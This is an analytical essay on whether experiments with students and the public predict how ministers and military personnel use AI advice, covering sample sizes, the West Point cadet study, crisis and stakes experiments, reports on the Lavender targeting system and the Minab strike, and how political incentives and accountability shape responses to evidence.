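| Elites in each arm | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.5 | 41 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 29 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 22 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 17 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 13 |

Recruiting more citizens is cheap but barely improves precision, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the politicians. With 50 politicians in each arm and an unlimited number of citizens, the smallest reliably detectable gap would still be 28 points. Reliably detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 430 politicians in each arm, even with 5,000 citizens in each, and the British House of Commons has only 650 members. In a cabinet of 22 split into two groups of 11, the effect of the advice itself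 would be detectable only if it were about 60 points or more.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly than a verdict of "no significant difference". If the experiment with 100 politicians estimated a gap of 3 points, the 95% interval would run from about −18 to 24, so politicians might respond much less or much more than citizens. To show that the two groups respond alike, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 10 points, and then show that the whole interval lay within 10 points of zero, which is impossible when the interval is about 40 points wide.

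Many studies of elites ask each person to make several decisions, which can yield more information from a small sample. Each extra decision adds less information than an extra person would, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Apart from the Israeli targeting experiments and Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations, which mainly concern pressure and stakes, the closest comparison on AI advice comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course there emailed 529 cadets about an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, and 236 took part in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who took part in an identical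 experiment in 2022.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether participants read that the advisor had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

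The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1%).

The rates of 3.9% for cadets (20 errors in 516 trials) and 9.0% for the public (143 in 1,592) probably understate how often each group followed wrong advice, because both totals appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or about 7.8%. A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues, which covers only trials with wrong advice, supports this reading. Its predicted error rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice,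 but both rates are about double the original figures.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because the researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch when the AI agreed, yet apparently counts as having rejected right advice. The researchers recorded 229 rejections in what must have been about 258 trials with right advice. The cadets are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer in all 229, since they got 77% of the practice aircraft right.

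A rough estimate shows how much initial accuracy could matter. If the cadets were as accurate in the later rounds as in practice, their first answer was right in about 200 of the 258 trials and wrong in about 60, and they kept the wrong answer in about 30 of those. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, so the same calculation gives them about 380 trials with a wrong first answer, which they kept in about 300. On these assumptions, the cadets rejected right advice half the time when they needed it, and the public 80% of the time. Accuracy may well have changed once the trials were timed, so neither figure is reliable, but the nearly equal percentages are only weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm.

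Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better at judging when to trust it. The design cannot establish this because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the comparison group, and more of the cadets were studying science or engineering (59% against 36%). The cadets all attended an American academy, while the comparison group lived in nine countries. A score of 52% on a choice between two answers is also about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stand by their answer.

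The three years between the surveys are another difficulty. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI. But hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots in that time, and people may have become more or less willing to accept a machine's answer. The analysis also gives little evidence that knowledge of AI explains the results, since neither participants' AI background nor their trust in AI predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

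The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that the advisor had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advisor was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. If ministers resemble the cadets in this respect, a sentence in a briefing about how well a forecasting system has performed in tests could affect how far they follow it, while the label "AI" might not.

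The cadets are also students, with an average age of 23, and they answered for course credit. Their training makes them a better guide to junior officers than other undergraduates would be, but junior officers are very different from defence ministers. Two groups of university-educated people of about the same age can differ twofold in how often they follow wrong advice, so "students" is too broad a category to generalise from, let alone to use as a stand-in for politicians.

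### Diplomats, legislators and senior officers

When studies have compared less experienced participants with more experienced ones, the direction of an effect has carried over more reliably than its size. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, gave the same task to 985 members of the American public and 147 State Department employees. Participants saw six pairs of invented countries and chose the one against which military action was more justified. The researchers independently varied each country's political system, religion, military strength, trade and alliance with the United States, and the reason for attacking it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

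State Department staff and the public were both less willing to justify attacking a democracy or an American ally, but nearly all the effects were larger among the staff. The two groups also differed in which features of the target country affected their answers. High trade with the United States made the staff less willing to justify an attack, while a strong military made the public more willing.

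Education may explain part of the gap. Members of the public with degrees were also more reluctant to attack democracies, and all of the staff had degrees, compared with 46% of the public sample. Attention may also contribute, since people who click through a survey without reading it dilute every effect, and diplomats presumably read questions about their work more carefully. If the same holds for AI advice, experiments on the public would show the correct direction of an effect but understate its size. The West Point results do not fit that pattern, because the more specialised group there was less affected by wrong advice.

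Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects decision-makers from common errors of judgement. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) cites research in which experienced decision-makers were less prone to loss aversion and better at choosing rules of thumb that suited their circumstances. But it also describes a 2018 study by Sheffer and colleagues, who gave the same decision tasks to serving legislators and ordinary citizens in three democracies. The legislators decided differently from the citizens and were, if anything, more prone to well-known errors of choice.

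Sheffer and colleagues suggest that elections may favour people with particular biases. If so, giving students a politician's knowledge or training would not reproduce those biases, because they would come from who wins office rather than from experience in it. The study undercuts the assumption that ministers must be safe from errors that students make, but it did not test advice from AI, so it cannot show that legislators are especially prone to automation bias.

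The groups can also reach different decisions from the same information, as Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found in 2006 when they compared students with military officers in a foreign policy scenario. Guntermann and Lenz single out the study as an exception to the generally close match between elite and public answers. An experimenter who had tested only the students would have misjudged what the officers would decide without advice, and therefore how often AI advice would contradict them.

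American politicians have responded to party advantage much like the public. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, asked local politicians, state legislators and members of the public about proposals that would weaken a minority party. One proposal would have let a state governor appoint the whole committee that draws electoral districts. Some participants knew that their own party would benefit, while others did not know which party would. Knowing that their own party would benefit raised support by 17 percentage points among local politicians, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public.

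The legislators' initial support was lower than the public's, at 0.34 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but support changed by almost the same amount in both groups. The higher figure for local politicians is harder to compare because they and the legislators considered different proposals, while the public considered both sets.

Bram also asked local politicians and the public abstract questions about minority rights, and on those questions the politicians were more protective of minority rights than the public. So politicians' attitudes, like those of people who rate AI advice, are a poor guide to their responses.

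That limits what can be learned from the most senior military sample, which comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. American generals and admirals come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of military AI systems in a hypothetical war and rated their trust in each system on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones. It was 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those that shared control with a person, and 0.31 lower when the system caused the most civilian deaths instead of the fewest.

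The officers distinguished sensibly between systems, but none had to accept or reject a recommendation. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer could believe that and still follow a wrong recommendation under pressure. Lushenko also had no comparison group from the public, so the study cannot show whether senior officers would make that mistake less often than students.

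### Who counts as an elite

Some of the disagreement between studies may arise because they use the word "elite" for very different people. Dietrich and colleagues use it for core decision-makers who hold top positions and have significant influence, such as prime ministers, ambassadors, senior judges and members of legislatures. In *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, a meta-analysis of experiments on public officials, the term covers all government officials, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats. Bram includes only elected politicians, and in one sample the median local politician came from a community of about 5,800 people.

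A town councillor may well read an AI's answer personally and decide alone what to make of it, whereas a finance minister has a department to do the reading. Both have won elections, so they may share whatever biases elections select for, but results from councillors are better evidence of how politicians think than of how ministers use advice.

The more narrowly researchers define political elites, the more their sample resembles a cabinet, but the fewer people it includes. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, point out that these populations are typically small, which makes it hard to get enough observations.

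### Who agrees to take part

Most politicians who are invited to take part in experiments ignore the invitation. Of the local politicians invited to Bram's first experiment, 7.3% started the survey and 3.7% finished it. Among state legislators, the response rate was 5.4% overall, nearly 15% in New Hampshire and under 1% in Oklahoma. No Californian legislators took part because they had no public email addresses. The local politicians who finished came from places with a median Democratic vote of 46%, compared with 39% for all the places on the contact list. At West Point, where the course director sent the invitation, 45% of the cadets took part.

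Low response need not bias a result, but it leaves a great deal to assumption. Suppose 5% of a country's legislators take part in an experiment and AI advice moves them by 20 points. The average effect on all legislators is then:

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × (effect on those who refused) = 1 + 0.95 × (effect on those who refused)

Suppose 5% of the politicians invited to a study take part, and AI advice shifts their judgments by an average of 20 points. The average shift for everyone invited would be 20 points if the others would have moved as far, but only 1 point if they would not have moved at all. Researchers can adjust for differences in party, age and region, but probably not for interest in AI, which may be the main reason a politician agrees to take part. Such volunteers might follow AI advice more readily than their colleagues, or they might know more about its faults.

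Elites are more likely to take part in experiments if they feel safe and see a benefit, and assurances of anonymity help them feel safe, according to Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021). But anonymity also changes what the experiment measures, because an anonymous politician cannot be blamed for following a machine, and blame is one of the main differences between a minister's decision and a student's. Anonymity can also rule out useful comparisons. When Haley Swedlund surveyed senior officials of foreign aid agencies, she had to promise not to identify their institutions, though she had too few respondents from each agency to test for differences between agencies anyway.

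Anti-corruption rules prevent many officials from accepting payment for taking part in studies. Dietrich and colleagues found that elites took part mainly because they believed the research would help their organisation work better, and that many were eager to see the results. Researchers might therefore recruit more officials by offering to show a ministry where its AI forecasts go wrong than by offering a gift card.

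Guntermann and Lenz mention that a staff member may fill in a questionnaire instead of the person named on it, which would be a serious error in a study of how ministers and their aides differ. Meeting participants in person reduces that risk but takes time. Heidi Hardt needed six months to run a five-minute experiment with 120 civilian and military officials at NATO.

### Serving ministers

Dietrich and colleagues describe experiments on current and former members of Israel's parliament, and they suggest cabinet members as possible stand-ins for presidents and prime ministers, who are often inaccessible. But the Israeli experiments concerned resolve in international crises and the influence of public opinion, not AI advice. The legislators in Sheffer and colleagues' study and the politicians in Bram's did not receive AI advice either, and the people who received it at West Point had never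 held office.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a serving minister with AI advice. A government could run such a trial without publishing it, so a lack of academic studies would not show that none had taken place. Former ministers would be easier to recruit and have much of the same experience, but they are no longer accountable for their decisions.

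## High stakes, crisis and time pressure

Even a serving minister who took part in an experiment would know that nothing depended on the answers. Many economists suspect that people make mistakes in experiments because wrong answers do them little harm, and that they would think harder if more were at stake. If so, a minister would follow bad AI advice less often in a war or a financial crisis than laboratory studies suggest.

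### Paying people a month's income

For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2019 with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were very large relative to local incomes. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of another kind for a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of two bonuses: 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a standard laboratory payment, or 13,000 shillings (about $130), slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

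The students received no advice, but two of the errors the researchers tried to provoke are relevant to how people use it. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The students used their phone number and year of birth to derive a number that came out at about 20 or about 80, then estimated, for example, how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each extra point in the irrelevant number raised their estimates by 0.49 points with the standard bonus and by 0.51 with the large one. If a month's income does not help people ignore a number they know to be arbitrary, it may do little to help them resist a wrong forecast from a system they respect.

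The other was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare something is when judging a warning sign. In one question, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Most people give answers far above 7.8%. The same calculation would apply if a government used AI to warn of an attack, because most alarms about a rare event are false even when the system is fairly accurate.

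The table shows how the larger bonus changed the share of correct answers. The last column gives the top of each 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Rare-event odds, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Rare-event odds, in numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
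| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinking | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The students tried harder when the bonus was large, spending 39% longer on each question, but an extra minute was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and economics students had predicted that performance would be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the standard one.

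Scores improved only on puzzles where a little checking exposes the error. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10, but then the total would be 120. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) finds a similar pattern in data from an earlier experiment. On a task with dots, raising rewards from the lowest level to the highest improved results by up to 23.6%. On a harder task with angles, where participants could not verify the answer by trying harder, the improvement was close to 2%.

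High stakes should therefore help a minister most with the parts of an AI's advice that somebody can check, such as the arithmetic in a costing or whether a cited report exists. They would probably help much less with a prediction that a hostile government will back down.

### Why a bonus is a weak stand-in for a crisis

Enke and colleagues chose questions with a correct answer so that people's preferences would not affect the results. They note that in other research, higher stakes often changed behaviour dramatically when the task depended on preferences or on what other players would do. A decision to rescue a bank or bomb a weapons factory depends on both reasoning and preferences. A crisis could therefore make a minister far more cautious about acting on an AI's recommendation without changing the minister's errors of reasoning.

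The bonus also carried no risk, because students who answered wrongly still received the basic fee. When a minister makes a mistake, other people can lose their lives or savings. Some research suggests that very large rewards can make people perform worse on tests of memory and motor skill, so even the direction of the effect of higher stakes is uncertain.

The Nairobi students were also under little time pressure. Sessions lasted about an hour, and no student needed the full 100 minutes allowed. When the stakes were higher, they slowed down by an average of 72 seconds a question. A finance minister with a failing bank may have to decide before the markets open on Monday, which leaves no time to slow down. In a crisis the stakes rise while the time available shrinks, and an experiment that changes only the stakes doesn't test that combination. A government can partly make up for the lack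 of time by putting more officials on the problem, which the students could not do.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Military experiments can come closer to these stakes, though participants only imagine them. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and asked participants whether they would approve simulated strikes. They compared strikes based on information from the system with strikes based on information from human intelligence officers.

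In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike was likely to kill many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. Schneier (2026) reproduced the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and a reader who had looked at the paper added that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike, and that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary.

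The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In a sample this large, strong evidence does not necessarily mean a large effect. If about 1,000 people took part in each experiment, half in each group, a gap of roughly 6 percentage points in approval would be statistically significant.

The finding is also narrow. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives the main question as whether personnel would defer more to AI intelligence or to human assessments. Comparing the two can reveal algorithm aversion but does not measure automation bias. If participants approved 70% of strikes recommended by officers and 60% of those recommended by the system, they would be averse to the algorithm but might still approve most of its mistaken targets.

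For the same reason, it is unclear whether the extra information improved decisions. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations", but removing the gap is an improvement only if the system deserves as much trust as the officers. Richer presentation can also make people follow an AI's mistakes more often, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

The effect of expected civilian deaths is probably the most useful result for predicting how ministers would behave. It suggests that higher stakes can change how willing people are to rely on a machine, even if they do little to improve reasoning, as in Nairobi. This may be partly because people want another person to share the responsibility.

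### The 20-second reports

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers involved first-hand. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The investigation reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

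The 20-second figure is thus one unnamed person's account of their own habit. Later accounts have attributed the habit to more people, including *Black Box Warfare*, which refers to reports that "many operators" approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Other officers also described checks lasting seconds, but Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye, as cited in The Conversation, that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts said that target officers were apparently content with an 80% probability. The British officer's account is second-hand, and the Israeli officer was describing what was possible and did not say how long anyone spent on a target.

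The Israeli army (IDF) disputes the central claims. In its reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously.

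The two accounts are partly consistent, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds. It asks what vetting takes place after the system first analyzes the data. An army can require independent checks while officers under pressure skip them. The army's reply describes the rules, while the officers describe what they did, so settling the matter would require timed records of approvals.

### Explaining the difference

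If the reports are broadly accurate, several things could explain why personnel would distrust a system in an experiment but approve its targets within seconds in a war.

Orders could explain much of the difference between officers and participants in the experiment. A participant can reject a strike without consequences for anyone. An officer whose superiors have already approved a list may follow it without trusting the machine at all. Abraham's report also describes a permissive policy on civilian casualties. If commanders had already decided how many deaths were acceptable, expected civilian harm would have been less likely to make an officer hesitate, even though it was what made participants in the experiment most reluctant.

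The number of targets matters too. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynet described constant pressure to supply more of them. *Black Box Warfare* reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Checking each for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in less than two eight-hour days. At half an hour each, they would need about 116 days. Officers may not have reviewed every name, but with lists that long, the time available can determine how thorough each check is, regardless of what anyone thinks of AI.

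RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure for numbers and fatigue. Repetition could contribute to automation bias, since people tend to stop checking a system that has usually seemed right. Someone seeing a replica for the first time won't have formed that habit.

Being observed may have made participants more careful, as one of Schneier's readers suggested. This is plausible in Israel, where personnel could have heard about the Lavender controversy and wanted to show that soldiers do think before they approve a strike. The press reports could also be misleading, because officers who speak to journalists may be unusually critical of what they saw, and six people are too few to show how common a practice was.

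Orders and workload seem the most likely explanation, because they require no change in what the officers thought of the system. Comparing approval times for targets from human analysts would help test this. If officers approved those just as quickly, the speed would be weak evidence of trust in AI. Automation bias would be much more plausible if they spent 20 seconds on Lavender's targets and 20 minutes on those from colleagues.

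AI can also save a decision-maker time by removing options. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The commander may weigh that target carefully and never learn what the system left out. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but experiments on accepting or rejecting one recommendation cannot detect the risk it describes. The West Point experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure because every participant worked under it.

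### Whyte's crisis simulations

Targeting is a repeated task, while Christopher Whyte's simulations put security professionals in unfolding crises, which are closer to what a cabinet faces. AI played different roles in these studies, so their results should not be pooled.

*Bolts from the blue* is the most relevant study. Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals under three conditions: no AI, AI as a decision aid, and AI with authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When AI was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

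Governments mostly propose to use AI as an aid, so on this evidence its presence alone would not make ministers hesitate. But people behaving as they normally do in a crisis still make mistakes. The reported results cover hesitation and requests for information, so they do not show whether participants recognised bad advice.

An earlier pair of experiments dealt with cyber conflict. Whyte (2023), in *Learning to trust Skynet*, found that technical expertise helped decision-makers judge how useful and credible information was. Believing that a human was involved weakened this benefit and made participants willing to act on less information. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* were also more willing to act when the information came from a human. Almost everything a minister reads has an official's name on it, so people's caution towards a machine might disappear by the time its output reaches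 the minister.

Another study examined AI as a threat. According to the VCU Wilder School, almost 700 emergency management and security professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. The attackers were human hackers, hackers with AI assistance, or a "strategic" AI program. Participants facing the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated and wanted more intelligence. A small group who believed AI could eventually replace their profession reacted the other way and took reckless risks. Whyte (2025) reports the same reversal in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, although the article's abstract describes only participants from across the United States.

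This last study suggests that an average can hide opposite reactions to AI in a crisis. This matters for a cabinet, where one minister's beliefs about AI may count for more than the average professional's. However, the study concerns fear of an enemy's AI rather than responses to advice, so it does not show how ministers would treat a recommendation.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's model Claude. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each decision,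 because many teams work at once and armed forces prepare targets in advance.

American officials cited in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These failures have different remedies. Old intelligence could have misled an officer who used no AI. If someone ignored a warning, the necessary information existed and a person or an organisation failed to act on it. To establish automation bias, investigators would need to show that the system wrongly recommended the school as a target, and that the people reviewing the recommendation accepted it despite having reason to reject it.

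Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public had no official account of what the system recommended, how old its data were, who saw the warnings or how long the review took. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports assurances from American commanders that people still decide when to strike. Even if a person made the final decision on Minab, they could have had too little time or the wrong information.

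The Minab strike is field evidence of a catastrophic error in a campaign that used AI, but it does not yet establish that AI caused the error. Because it is a single case that drew attention for its terrible result, it also cannot establish how often such errors happen or whether officers without AI would have made fewer.

### From operators to ministers

An operator decides whether a particular person or building meets rules set by others, while a minister is more likely to decide once whether the armed forces may use a system and how much expected civilian harm they may accept. In Abraham's account of Lavender, the closest equivalent to a minister's decision is the sweeping approval to adopt the lists, which came before any officer spent 20 seconds checking a target.

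Operators' behaviour can still help a minister make that choice by showing whether trained people will check recommendations under realistic conditions, and therefore whether promised human review would be an effective safeguard. It is a poor guide to how the minister will treat AI advice. A minister who approves a policy once is not exposed to the repetition that can make an operator careless after approving thousands of targets, though months of routine briefings from the same system could have a similar effect. A minister may also be able to delay a decision when an operator cannot.

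Cabinet ministers also see the stakes in a different form. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* saw the expected harm from a particular strike, and this made them more reluctant to rely on AI. A minister might instead read a policy paper that gives an error rate of 10%. If the armed forces acted on 1,000 of the system's identifications, about 100 people would be wrongly identified, but the minister would approve the policy without seeing any of their names. Ministers making such a decision may not be as cautious as the participants were.

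Workload is easier to predict. Shereshevsky's example compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. A reviewer who needs half an hour per target can check 16 in an eight-hour shift, so 50 a day would take four reviewers. A minister who approves the system with only one reviewer has also decided that most targets will get a much shorter check or none.

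## Political incentives and personal accountability

Ministers want their policies to work, but unlike laboratory participants who are scored only on accuracy, they also have to stay in office, keep the support of their party and any coalition partners, and protect a reputation for consistency. A minister can therefore reject an AI's recommendation even while believing it is correct.

### When a minister would switch

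Suppose a government already has a policy and an AI recommends a different one. From the minister's own point of view, switching makes sense if:

value of success × gain in the probability of success > political cost of switching

The value is what success is worth to the minister, in the same units as the cost. The gain is how much more likely the minister thinks success would be under the new policy. The cost includes lost votes, a broken promise, an angry coalition partner and the embarrassment of a reversal.

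In an invented case, success is worth 100, the present policy has a 40% chance of working and the recommended one has a 70% chance. The improvement is worth 30, so the minister should switch if switching has no downside. If it has a downside of 40, the minister keeps the worse policy. An option with a 75% chance of working would not change the decision, because the improvement would be worth only 35. If the present policy had a 65% chance, no advice could justify a switch with that downside, since even certain success would add only 35.

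More accurate AI can also leave the minister's decision unchanged. Suppose success is worth 100, and switching raises the chance of success by 0.3 if the AI is right and lowers it by 0.3 if the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, worth 15. With one that is right 95% of the time, it is 0.27, worth 27. The better system changes the decision only if the political damage from switching is between 15 and 27. Below 15, the minister would have followed the older system anyway, and above 27, the minister would follow neither.

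The weight on advice could look normal in all of these cases. A minister might first put the gain at 0.1 and then read an AI's estimate of 0.5. If the minister moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate, as people in experiments typically do, the new estimate is 0.26. That gain is worth 26, which is enough to justify switching if switching costs 20, but not if it costs 40. So even if the laboratory result about beliefs transfers exactly, the advice could decide the policy or have no effect on it.

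Switching to the AI's recommendation can also benefit the minister politically. If the AI recommends what the party already wants, switching might bring political credit worth 20, and the minister would gain even if it lowered the chance of success by up to 0.2. The minister could therefore reject good advice in March and follow bad advice in April without changing their opinion of the AI, and would have responded the same way to a human economist who made the same two recommendations. An observer might mistake this for algorithm aversion followed by automation bias.

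The rule is crude because it ignores that ministers can often make switching less damaging, for instance by waiting until after an election or getting a colleague's agreement first. It also doesn't account for how accountability, political conviction and the experience of power can distort a minister's estimate of the gain.

### Accountability to a known audience

People who must answer for a decision may not check an AI's advice more carefully than anonymous volunteers do. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their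 views towards it. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to put the extra effort into defending it.

What people have to answer for also affects how they make decisions. People who must explain how they reached a decision have a reason to weigh the evidence evenly, while those who will be judged only on the result have more reason to justify past choices, including failing ones. Ministers face both kinds of accountability, but they do not usually work under the conditions that favour careful thought.

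| Condition that favours careful thought | A minister's usual position |
|---|---|
| Knowing about the accountability before forming a view | Ministers know they will have to answer, but the party has often taken a position already |
| An audience with unknown views | Party, press and opposition have mostly declared theirs |
| An audience that cares about accuracy | Auditors do; rivals and supporters often care more about who wins |
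| An audience that judges how the decision was made | Courts, auditors and public inquiries do; elections mostly turn on results |
| A well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask | Some parliamentary committees qualify |

An auditor who asks how a minister used an AI's forecast of grant applications would come closest to providing the helpful kind of accountability. But the minister's own party reacts on the day of the decision, usually long before an audit.

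Working professionals can be influenced by a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. These results differed considerably from those of laboratory studies.

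Research on automation bias is similarly split. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that laboratory participants made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

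The instruction may have added little because pilots are already accountable for their flying. The same could be true of ministers. If so, a new rule making a minister responsible for any use of AI would matter less than whether the minister sees checking the output as part of the job.

### Unwelcome figures

The best evidence on how politicians read inconvenient facts comes from Danish city councillors, who run schools and elderly care and regularly decide whether to outsource such services to private firms. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 councillors to a survey in 2014, and 954 took part. The councillors first stated their views on public and private provision, then said which of two suppliers performed better according to a small table.

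In one version, councillors saw that 107 parents were satisfied with the public school and 32 were dissatisfied, compared with 47 and 9 for the private school. The public school had more satisfied parents, but the private school had a higher satisfaction rate, 84% compared with 77%. Other councillors saw the numbers swapped, or saw the schools labelled only A and B. A parallel experiment used road maintenance instead of schools.

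With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. With the labels "public" and "private", 84% to 98% of those whose views the figures most strongly supported chose correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures most strongly contradicted. At the low end, political conviction pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary Danes showed a similar bias in the school experiment but no clear bias in the one about roads.

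The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias, so in a third experiment they gave councillors one, three or five lines of results from two providers of physical rehabilitation. When the private provider had done better, more evidence increased the bias. The study's estimates imply that, between one line of evidence and five, correct answers rose from 77% to 92% among the firmest supporters of private provision and fell from about 50% to about 42% among the firmest supporters of public provision. When the public provider had done better, the amount of evidence made no significant difference to the bias. Among ordinary citizens, it made no significant difference in either case.

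An AI can lengthen a briefing with almost no effort, and this is a reason not to assume that a longer one will be more persuasive. But every added line showed much the same gap between the providers, and all of them were presented in a single sitting. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen argue that evidence does eventually change political attitudes, because few politicians can deny unambiguous facts for years and remain credible. In terms of the switching rule, refusing to move eventually becomes politically damaging in itself.

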